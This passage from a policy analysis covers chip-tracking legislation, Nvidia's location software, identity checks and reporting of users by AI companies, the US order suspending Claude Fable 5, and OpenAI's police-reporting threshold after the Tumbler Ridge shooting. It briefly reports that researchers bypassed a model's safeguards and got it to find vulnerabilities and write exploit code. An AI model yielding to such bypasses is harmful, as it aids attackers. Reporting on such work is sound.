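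CSIS raises the more practical difficulty that a missing signal may mean only that a chip is switched off or offline. Large cloud companies seldom run all their chips at once, and some data centers have no internet connection for security reasons. Operators of these offline data centers could use inspections or attestations instead, which is presumably why the bill offers a choice, but smugglers would also prefer whichever method is easiest to cheat.

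Using pings to check chips' locations costs little compared with the chips themselves. CSIS estimates that the software update would cost under $1 million, and that a worldwide network of 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia made $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips to the China region in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland.

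The signed answer identifies the chip but doesn't describe its work, so whoever runs the server can't tell from a ping whether the chip is training a language model or forecasting the weather, or who is renting it. CSIS notes that a chip in Singapore might be serving an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

### From introduction to a 42–0 vote

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in spring 2025 that he wanted rules to track exported chips and to stop a chip from starting up unless it was properly licensed. The bill that he, Huizenga and six colleagues from both parties introduced on May 15 focused on tracking. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan also called for the government to explore location checks.

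In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims by American experts that such chips could reveal their location or be disabled remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips contained any backdoor. With its slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware.", the company both reassured Chinese buyers and argued against mandates from Washington.

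Nvidia was meanwhile building software close to what the bill's sponsors wanted. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes optional software, which Nvidia had demonstrated privately by December 2025, that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia sold the product, later named Fleet Intelligence, mainly as a way for data center operators to monitor their own machines.

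The industry's trade groups nevertheless opposed a mandate. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026). In a joint letter, CCIA and other trade groups asked Congress to have the government's standards institute evaluate the technology before requiring anything.

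On March 26 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Earlier that month the Justice Department had charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports. The prosecution gave members a concrete case to cite. The bill already had sponsors from both parties, so it might have passed comfortably anyway, though perhaps not unanimously.

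The industry was also divided. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a June letter backing the bill from several companies, including GeoComply, which checks the location of internet users for other businesses. Firms like GeoComply could make money from a mandate, so they have a financial interest in the bill, as do the chipmakers who oppose it. Their support still gives legislators some companies to cite when others say the technology doesn't exist.

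The defense bill that the House passed did not include Huizenga's amendment or any comparable chip provisions, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. By November, the proposal's best chance of becoming law was the Senate's version of the defense bill, which negotiators from both chambers would have to reconcile with the House's.

### The controversy over Nvidia and Megaspeed

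American prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought large numbers of Nvidia's chips, smuggled some of them to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On November 12, 2026, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports about his relationship with Alice Huang, who was an executive at Megaspeed and is not related to him. Nvidia reinstated him eleven days later.

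Nobody has proved the central allegations. American officials say Alice Huang had contact with a Chinese spy agency, according to WBJB's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Jensen Huang acknowledges the relationship but says he didn't believe she was a spy and never gave her confidential information. The attorney general said in November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion about her, according to *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Beijing calls the espionage claims unfounded.

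Huang has changed his account of chip smuggling. In 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, he said he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Los Angeles Times, *'I need to be more careful'*, 2026). He added that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed, but had stopped selling to it after Megaspeed blocked some inspections (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

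Weeks earlier, Huang had said that Nvidia "counted every one" of Megaspeed's processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. It is unclear how the company did so if it could not inspect everything. Under the Chip Security Act, Commerce could require a report whenever a location check fails, so officials wouldn't have to rely on the seller's word. But a location check would not have addressed everything that angered the senators. In his opening statement, reproduced in Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also complained that Chinese developers were remotely using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Those chips would pass a location check because they are where they should be, and only remote-access controls would affect them.

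The bill had been before Congress for eighteen months when the controversy damaged its most powerful opponent. Sponsors used the news to push to include it in the defense package, and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said he would work to keep the chip measures in, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports. Foster said his colleagues had become more supportive. The White House, which had backed Nvidia's lobbying against a different chip bill a year earlier, helped draft parts of one companion measure but did not publicly endorse the three measures.

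Scott gave the last approval the sponsors needed on December 3, shortly before he opened the hearing. Eastland's sources said the bills had changed little and that congressional leaders might release the final defense package within days. Both chambers still had to pass it and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed a defense package every year for half a century, so the bill's inclusion makes enactment likely. Members will also be voting on military pay and weapons, so the result will be weak evidence of how many would have backed chip tracking alone.

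### Nvidia's change of position

Foster also said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, in technical discussions, that of course the company could do what the bill would require, but that they never put it in writing. This comes from Infobae's account of an interview he gave to MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The story would be thin evidence on its own, because it comes from one participant who is also a sponsor of the bill, but the company's behavior fits it well.

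On November 30, three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that smaller specialist cloud companies outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence. The software already covered more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia also planned physical inspections. At the hearing, Huang described Fleet Intelligence as a tool against smuggling.

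Nvidia, the leading chipmaker, has imposed location checks on its own customers, so it is hard to keep calling such checks "potentially infeasible." However, locating cooperative customers' chips is easier than finding chips that people want to hide. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged the original, voluntary version unlikely to stop much smuggling because operators could decline to install it. Compulsory use removes that option for companies that buy openly from Nvidia, but it does nothing about chips that a shell company has already resold, unless someone notices that they have stopped responding.

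Nvidia's customers also know that the company could relax its policy once the hearings are over. Nvidia could not relax a statute, which would also bind its competitors.

### Whether tracking drives away foreign buyers

The industry's most serious objection is commercial. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents large technology companies, predicts that Chinese firms would advertise their chips as "tracking-free". He calls foreign worries about American technology unfounded but argues that a government mandate would reinforce them. CSIS adds that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter jet, partly over concern that the United States could control it through its software. It also compares the location checks to the Clipper chip, which foreign competitors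 used to market their own products.

Supporters reply that the alternatives are worse for trade. The Action Fund argues that without tracking, the United States must either block sales to places where smuggling is common or let the smuggling continue. It cites an estimate that smugglers moved 140,000 chips to China in 2024. If officials could confirm where chips were, they could let Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates buy more of them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), an early text of the bill, says tracking could allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries.

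That benefit is less certain than the burden. The June amendment requires Commerce to mandate tracking, but only to make recommendations about relaxing export limits in return. A buyer in Kuala Lumpur would have to accept tracking before knowing whether it could buy more chips.

The Action Fund also says that companies would keep location data to themselves unless they found a problem. The June amendment doesn't guarantee this. It lets Commerce keep its own record of every exported chip's location and user, and demand the information it needs for that record, so foreign buyers who suspect that the US government will know where their chips are could be right.

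Still, the objection probably overstates the law's effect. China questioned Nvidia in 2025 about features that the company said did not exist, so Beijing can claim that American chips are used for spying whether or not Congress passes the law. Nvidia also now requires many foreign customers to accept tracking. Buyers who need the fastest chips have few other suppliers, at least until Chinese or European manufacturers catch up. The industry council's preferred alternative, more staff for the Bureau of Industry and Security, would presumably mean more American officials asking to enter foreign data centers, which some governments might dislike more than a remote location check.

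Sales figures would help settle the matter. If foreign cloud companies respond to Nvidia's new requirement by ordering fewer chips or switching suppliers, the objection will look much stronger.

### Why privacy mattered so little

Opponents of the Chip Security Act have mostly raised privacy as a concern of foreign customers, and seldom as a right that the bill would violate. No campaign like the one against the 1998 bank rule appeared, and most Americans polled by the AI Policy Institute in June said they supported the bill.

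Location checks are easier to accept partly because chips in the United States are exempt, so hardly any American voter or business would have to report where its machines are. The chips' owners are also companies, which may worry about trade secrets but have no personal privacy at stake, and the checks don't read what users type.

The bill's scope did come up in March, when the latest draft seemed to extend it. Flynn objected that the draft raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", which he said would worsen foreign buyers' fears about privacy. The phrase does not appear in the June amendment. Congress may have dropped it for reasons other than his objection, but removing it kept the bill at the lowest of the four levels of monitoring.

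The amendment allows the Commerce Department to record each chip's "current end-user" but does not define the term. The department could interpret it as the data center, in which case the record would list companies that own chips, or as the data center's customers, in which case a location law would also be a form of customer identification.

The other is Nvidia's own software, which collects much more than location. Jacobs says it gathers data on power use, how busy each processor is and how heavily it uses its memory. The Action Fund argues, correctly, that a ping is harmless by comparison, because power patterns could reveal when a company is training a model. But customers whose chips are tracked by Fleet Intelligence give Nvidia some of the data needed for workload monitoring, and the government can ask Nvidia for that data without a new law.

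### Licenses to run a chip

Under the Chip Security Act, officials would learn that a chip had gone missing, but the chip would keep working for whoever had it. The government could cut off the dealer or prosecute the smugglers, but neither would bring the chip back. Foster plans to propose in 2027 that advanced chips need a license to operate and verify it before they run. This would revive the half of his original plan that the 2025 bill left out. Ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* compares the idea to a digital lock.

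In one design, the chip would store a license signed by a government or manufacturer that expired after, say, three months. The chip would check the license each time it started up, and would not run if the signature was invalid or the license had expired. Only legitimate owners could renew the license, so a smuggled chip would stop working within three months. This would deter smuggling far better than tracking does, because nobody would pay much for a chip that was about to stop working.

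The licensing proposal would also be hard to distinguish from a kill switch. Whoever renews the licenses could disable a data center by not renewing them, and a fault or cyberattack on the licensing system might disable many at once. Foreign governments would have to trust Washington to keep renewing licenses during trade disputes. The F-35 comparison fits this proposal quite well, though it seems strained when applied to a ping.

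Much of the coalition behind the Chip Security Act has defended it by saying that it contains no mechanism for disabling chips. The Action Fund, like Nvidia, rejected kill switches, and it would have to abandon that position to support Foster's new bill. Nvidia can accept tracking now that it sells the software, but it would have much stronger reasons to resist a lock. The members who voted 42–0 for the Chip Security Act, which was not supposed to interfere with how chips work, have not said how they would vote on a bill meant to disable some chips.

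Foster would have some advantages. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and anger at Nvidia may last into the new year. Eighty-six percent of voters endorsed an "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, which suggests that the idea sounds attractive, at least before anyone has explained who would control it. If the licenses applied only to exported chips, many legislators might see them as a tougher version of a law they had just passed.

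If chips inside the United States needed licenses too, American cloud companies, universities and AI developers would need government permission to keep their computers running. An administration could attach conditions to renewing a license, such as a limit on training runs, or refuse to renew the license of a company it disliked. Howard's warning about concentrated power would then apply to chips as well as models. Some Republicans who support tracking chips exported to countries such as Malaysia would probably oppose licensing chips used in the United States.

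## Identity checks and police reports by AI companies

Chip tracking affects almost no one who uses AI, but the companies that serve the models ask some users for a passport or driver's license, scan conversations for signs of danger and report a few people to the police. They do this mostly under their own policies. In 2026 two governments pressed them to do more. The US government ordered one company to block foreigners from using its best models. Canadian ministers threatened legislation after a mass killing by someone whom another company had banned from its chatbot without telling the police.

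### Who has to show identification

OpenAI first introduced identity checks for software developers. In April 2025 it announced that organizations might have to verify themselves to use its most advanced models through its developer platform. Verification required a government identity document from a supported country. Each document could verify only one organization every 90 days, so a banned developer could not easily return under a new name. People who only used ChatGPT did not need to verify themselves. OpenAI has since used software to estimate which ChatGPT users are under 18, and adults wrongly classified as minors can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document.

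Anthropic can check ordinary users' identities for reasons other than age. It published a new privacy policy on June 8, 2026, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* (2026), and the policy took effect on July 8. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* limits the changes to consumer accounts, both free and paid. Business customers have separate terms but can also face checks. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic asks a company for its legal name, address and registration number, and asks its representative for a photo ID.

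To pass Anthropic's identity check, a person needs a physical passport, driver's license or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, student cards or digital licenses. Someone without a current government document or a phone with a camera therefore can't pass, whatever they want to use Claude for.

Anthropic hasn't published a list of models that require identification. It may ask users for identification when they try to use "certain capabilities", during routine checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. TechCrunch's *Anthropic says Claude may want to see your ID* (2026) quotes Anthropic employee Thariq Shihipar as saying that the change applied to a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal. A spokesperson would not say how many users this included. The policy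 also lets Anthropic require identification to create an account, enforce its terms or investigate misuse. The company could therefore check far more people without changing its policy again.

### What a leak would expose

Persona, a San Francisco company, collects and holds the documents and selfies for Anthropic. Anthropic can look at the records, for example to review an appeal, but says it does not copy the images to its own systems or use them to train models. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps the records, but did not immediately tell TechCrunch how long. The US government can demand records from Persona.

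Some users object to the company that holds the data as much as to the check itself. Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, chose Persona for age checks earlier in 2026 but quickly dropped it after users protested. Many disliked Persona's link to Peter Thiel, a supporter of President Trump whose investment firm backs the company. The case shows that protests can change a company's policy, but it doesn't show what share of Discord's users would have refused the check.

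CyberInsider's *Anthropic to introduce age and ID checks for Claude users* reports that Anthropic may collect images of a user's identity document, the birth date and document number on it, photographs or video of the user, and a template of the user's facial geometry. A thief could use most of this to impersonate the user to a bank. Victims can replace a stolen password or passport, but they can't easily change their facial geometry. According to the Miami Herald, Illinois law protects this kind of facial data as biometric information.

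Such leaks have happened. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that a breach at a customer service contractor might have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users. Many of these users had sent in their documents to appeal a decision about their age, much as Anthropic's flagged users would to appeal a decision about their account.

Persona does not hold the conversations, so a thief who broke into only its systems would not learn what anyone had asked Claude. But an investigator with legal demands for both Persona and Anthropic could link months of questions to a verified name. That link matters more for people who use a free account under an invented name than for subscribers, whose payment cards already identify them.

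Age checks can expose much less personal information. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* describes a check by another company, Yoti, which deletes the selfie or document as soon as it has established the user's age and tells Anthropic only whether the user passed. This works because the question has a yes-or-no answer that nobody needs to look up again. A company that wants to stop a banned user from coming back has to keep some information about that person.

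### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards against hacking. On June 12, both were unavailable to everyone.

The cause was a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that it ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a license, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. The order restricted access by nationality,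 but Americans lost access as well because Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position.

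The government eased its controls on June 26, letting a list of trusted organizations use Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

Commerce's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But the rule requires a release of the technology itself, such as source code. Fable users receive answers and never see the model's weights, and the department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that a foreign company can copy some of a model's abilities by asking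 it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The order also covered foreigners from every country, while a regulation Lutnick cited to support it covers only military intelligence users from a few named countries.

A company sued on June 23, and the government lifted the controls a week later. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not required to.

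If Anthropic had already known every user's nationality, it could have obeyed the order by cutting off only foreigners. It would have kept its American customers, and the government would have faced fewer complaints from Americans. Identity checks meant to stop fraud can therefore make it easier to exclude people by nationality later. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Anthropic's current checks would not be enough for such controls, because the company accepts driver's licenses, which many foreigners living in the United States have.

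The order also probably didn't cause the July privacy policy. Anthropic published the policy four days before the letter arrived, if PPC Land's date is right. Shihipar said that an update was made on June 17, after the order, but that it concerned appeals and had nothing to do with Fable or Mythos.

The suspension did lead to more monitoring in another way. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, coordinate its release plans with officials, and disclose malicious use of the two models, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). Commerce kept the right to reimpose them if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic said it had promised to notify the government of significant "misuse patterns", which may or may not include users' names. It already kept Fable customers'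 data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. The commitment to report on users' conduct came out of an export order, without debate in any legislature.

Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a transparent and fair process. Its users would also benefit from such a law if it specified what the company may tell officials about them.

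### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

A few months before the Fable order, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government retaliated by putting the company on a national security blacklist, Reuters reports. The Defense Department wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose, and denied that it planned mass surveillance of Americans.

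The blacklisting limited the use of Anthropic's products by defense contractors and military agencies. According to Fortune (2026), Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, in early June rejected the company's petition against its designation as a "supply chain risk". A court case over the designation was then unresolved.

The dispute gives people who distrust the state as an overseer two reasons for their view. A company that had the government as a customer was willing to lose military business to keep a written limit on domestic surveillance, and the government then punished the company for insisting on that limit. The dispute does not prove that the department would have spied on Americans.

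The second reason matters more for monitoring AI users. A company can't easily refuse to give officials its users' records if they can blacklist it or cut it off from foreign customers overnight. Nobody has shown that the Fable order was retaliation, although some reports blamed personality clashes between the company and the administration. The Commerce Department issued the order and gave its own reason for it.

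People who trust the government may see the same events differently. Elected officials answer to voters and may reasonably object when a private supplier decides which lawful things the military can do. But most Americans in ITIF's poll thought technology companies should be allowed to set such limits, so many seem to want companies and the government to restrain each other.

### Cato's case against customer identification

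The Cato Institute sets out eight premises behind "know your customer" rules for AI and argues that most fail. Its main example is a rule that makes AI companies monitor customers who do cybersecurity work. A business would have to tell the AI company how many accounts it wants, what share it will use for cyber tasks and what those tasks are. The AI company would keep the logs for at least 30 days.

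Both sides agree that Americans can generally do business without reporting to the government, so supporters of checks and reports need to show that some transactions are clearly riskier than others. Cato doubts that anyone can separate dangerous cyber work from routine work such as testing a company's own defenses. It argues that regulators would apply the rules broadly and that some firms might avoid the field. Supporters can respond by basing the rules on something measurable instead of the subject of a customer's work. Egan and Heim would use the amount of compute, and a developer could use access to one unusually capable model.

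Identity checks also make sense only if the alternatives are inadequate. Cato would first try heavier penalties, better-funded investigators and stronger computer security, and says nobody has tested these rigorously enough to justify going further. Better security would help against every attacker, including those who never use AI. But heavier penalties do little to deter someone who expects to remain anonymous, and identity checks are meant to remove that anonymity.

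The next premise is that knowing more about customers leads to timely enforcement. Here Cato relies on banks, which must report every cash transaction above $10,000, even by a customer they have known for decades. It cites a single year in which bank reporting cost $59 billion and produced 28 million reports but only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency:

28,000,000 reports ÷ 275 investigations ≈ 102,000 reports per investigation

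Congress found in 2001 that the volume of reports was hindering law enforcement. These figures are a serious warning against broad reporting, but they count only one agency's investigations. The FBI and others use the same reports, and some criminals may avoid banks because of them. A scheme for a few hundred large AI customers would produce far fewer reports than one that covers everyone's cash transactions.

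Cato doubts that companies can detect illegal activity precisely. In its best example, two people type the same request to map a network's exposed services. One is testing the defenses of a rural hospital system, and the other belongs to a ransomware gang. The company can't tell from the request which is which, and if it asks, the criminal will lie. He could also spread his work over several accounts or run an open model on his own machine.

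The best reply is that the example also shows why identity is useful. If the company has verified that the first person works for the hospital, it can answer her and refuse the stranger. Without identification, it has to refuse both or help both. A criminal can steal an identity, but this is harder than opening a free account. The reply fails for open models, because no company can check who is using them.

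Cato's argument is strongest against the premise that the company won't collect unnecessary data or misuse it. Descriptions of cyber work could reveal a firm's plans or its clients' unfixed weaknesses, and thousands of them in one place would give a thief a list of targets. Banks have to keep their records for five years, and regulators might want the same from AI companies. Researchers and journalists who knew about the logs might stop asking how attacks work. A rule could limit the danger by requiring proof of identity but no description of the work, or by requiring companies to delete documents after the check, as Yoti does. However, a company would be less able to spot misuse without the descriptions, and deleting documents would leave investigators with fewer records.

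The argument's last two premises are that detection leads to enforcement and that enforcement serves the public. Cato expects American agencies to struggle against criminals abroad and to pursue small firms because they are easier targets. Compliance costs would also protect the largest AI companies from competitors. But an AI company can close a foreign attacker's account without a court or a subpoena, so identifying attackers can be useful even when they cannot be prosecuted. The burden on small firms is harder to address without exempting them.

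Cato also worries that the government would quietly deputize AI companies, much as a banking law lets the Treasury designate institutions as its agents. But users might then gain Fourth Amendment protection against the companies' searches.

The institute accepts checks when a developer gives a small set of partners early access to its most capable systems. Its position is therefore compatible with the list of trusted organizations that could use Mythos 5 from June 26, but not with requiring identification from everyone who asks a chatbot about computer security.

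### The threshold OpenAI applied before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, first two family members at home and then six people at a school. In June 2025, OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT conversations, which reportedly included scenarios of gun violence. Employees discussed telling the Canadian police but decided against it and banned the account. She got around the ban with a second account, according to paNOW's *OpenAI did not respect Canadian privacy laws in developing ChatGPT, probe finds* (2026).

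According to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, when OpenAI's systems found a user who seemed to be planning to harm others, a small team of trained reviewers read the conversations. They contacted the police if they found "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

The threshold required a risk to be both credible and imminent. A risk is credible if the reviewers think it could be real, rather than a joke, a short story or a passing fantasy, and imminent if the harm is likely to happen soon. A credible plan for an attack the following winter could therefore fall below the threshold. Because OpenAI has not published the messages, outsiders can't judge whether the reviewers applied the rule badly or the rule was too narrow.

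It is also uncertain whether a report would have prevented the shooting. Hannaford (2026) notes that the police had already dealt with the attacker. They removed firearms from the home in 2024 and returned them less than a month before the attack. He takes this as a reason to doubt that regulating AI would have helped. But on his timeline, the police still had the guns when OpenAI closed the account, so a report might have given the police a reason not to return them.

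### How many false alarms a wider search would produce

Suppose that a chatbot has 1.2 billion users, somewhat more than the 900 million a week that ChatGPT had in February 2026, and that one in a million is planning serious violence. The company's software catches 99 percent of these people and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would then produce

true alerts: 1,200 × 0.99 ≈ 1,200

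false alerts: 1,199,998,800 × 0.001 ≈ 1,200,000

Only about one alert in a thousand would concern a dangerous person. In a country with 20 million users, the software would flag about 20 dangerous people and 20,000 harmless ones. It is very accurate by ordinary standards, and far more accurate than any known tool for judging people's intentions, but it fails because harmless users outnumber dangerous ones a million to one. Message scanning in Europe faces the same difficulty.

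Human reviewers can remove most of the errors. At ten minutes per alert, 1.2 million alerts would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 people working full time for a year. A large company could afford that, but the reviewers would read the private conversations of more than a million innocent people. If the reviewers passed on 90 percent of the true alerts and 1 percent of the false ones, the police would receive about 1,070 correct reports and 12,000 mistaken ones.

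A stricter threshold would make a larger share of reports correct but miss more dangerous users. If requiring an imminent threat cut the mistaken reports to 1,200 and the correct ones to 535, nearly a third of the reports would be correct, but more than half of the dangerous users would go unreported. All these rates are invented, but any company that reports users faces this tradeoff, and OpenAI chose a threshold that favors fewer mistaken reports.

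The right balance also depends on what happens to people who are wrongly flagged. Anthropic deliberately sets Fable's filters to block many harmless requests about computer security, and the fix it made in June blocks more of them. It can do so because blocked requests go to an older model. But a mistaken police report can send officers to the home of a novelist or someone in a mental health crisis.

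### What ministers and privacy advocates wanted

Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, summoned OpenAI's safety officials to Ottawa in late February and said afterward that they had offered no substantial new measures. Sean Fraser, the justice minister, said the government would make changes if the company didn't do so quickly. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wanted a national minimum standard for when companies must contact the police. In early March, Solomon told OpenAI's chief executive that Canadian experts should help assess flagged conversations, according to Hannaford.

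OpenAI promised direct contacts with Canadian police and revised its rules. It said it would have reported the attacker's messages under its new procedures (Osman, 2026, *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears*). The company thus started reporting more users before Parliament had passed any law.

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposes a law requiring AI companies to report more conversations to police. He argues that companies should instead have to publish their standards for escalating a case and, each year, the total number of disclosures they make to police and governments. If the published standards looked too strict, the government could set a uniform one. He points out that a minister had to call a meeting with executives to learn how OpenAI's policy worked. He also argues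 that a duty to report conversations would be hard to confine to AI, because he sees little difference between a chatbot and email.

Transparency could have changed the decision in June 2025 only by exposing the threshold to criticism beforehand. But if a company reported how many people it referred to the police, and the police reported how many of those people were dangerous, legislators could replace the invented rates above with real ones.

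Other experts want more regulation than Geist does but share his caution about reporting. Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, want a law requiring chatbot companies to assess risks, publish plans to reduce them and answer to an independent regulator. They warn that a law focused on reporting would raise privacy problems without addressing how companies design their products. Owen also told Osman that companies already monitor conversations without regulation, so a law could limit the practice as well as extend it.

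Hannaford, writing for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a legal advocacy group, made the broadest objection. He argues that companies would report anything faintly suspicious to avoid penalties. The lawsuit that a victim's family has brought against OpenAI for not warning the police could have the same effect. He also cites Section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects people against unreasonable searches, and a Supreme Court ruling that the state cannot use intermediaries to get around it. This objection is strongest against a law that compels companies to report lawful conversations, and weakest against a company that voluntarily reports a specific threat.

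Hannaford is also worried about Bill C-22, which the government introduced in March 2026. It would make it easier for police to find out who is behind an account, because they could obtain a subscriber's details on reasonable grounds to suspect a crime, instead of the stricter standard of reasonable grounds to believe there was one. The government could also make some providers keep metadata, such as when and where people used a service, for up to a year. The definition of a provider is broad enough to include AI companies. The bill would not make them report users, and police would still need a judge's approval for the data.

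Canada's privacy commissioners did not take a side on whether AI companies should have a duty to disclose risks to the authorities. In May the federal commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, and three provincial colleagues found that OpenAI had broken privacy law when it collected personal data to train ChatGPT. OpenAI agreed to tell users that it may review their chats and to advise them not to share sensitive information. Dufresne called the duty to disclose a separate and important question that Parliament might take up, and said that Canadians had to be protected, paNOW reports.

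In a survey for the federal commissioner about a year before the shooting, 62 percent of Canadians thought the government respected their privacy rights, and 40 percent thought businesses did. Canadians might therefore find a standard set by the government more acceptable than one OpenAI sets for itself. But the largest group in the Angus Reid Institute's March poll wanted companies to report only illegal activity, and that rule might not have covered the attacker's messages.

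Any bill would also have to pass Parliament, where the opposition Conservatives wanted chatbot companies to owe their users a duty of care without sacrificing privacy. Michelle Rempel Garner, a Conservative member, had already proposed an online safety bill that covered AI and let a judge, not a government body, decide when anyone could access personal information. The culture minister said he was interested in discussing parts of it with her. In May, Solomon was still considering what OpenAI had told the government about the shooting and had not decided what to do.
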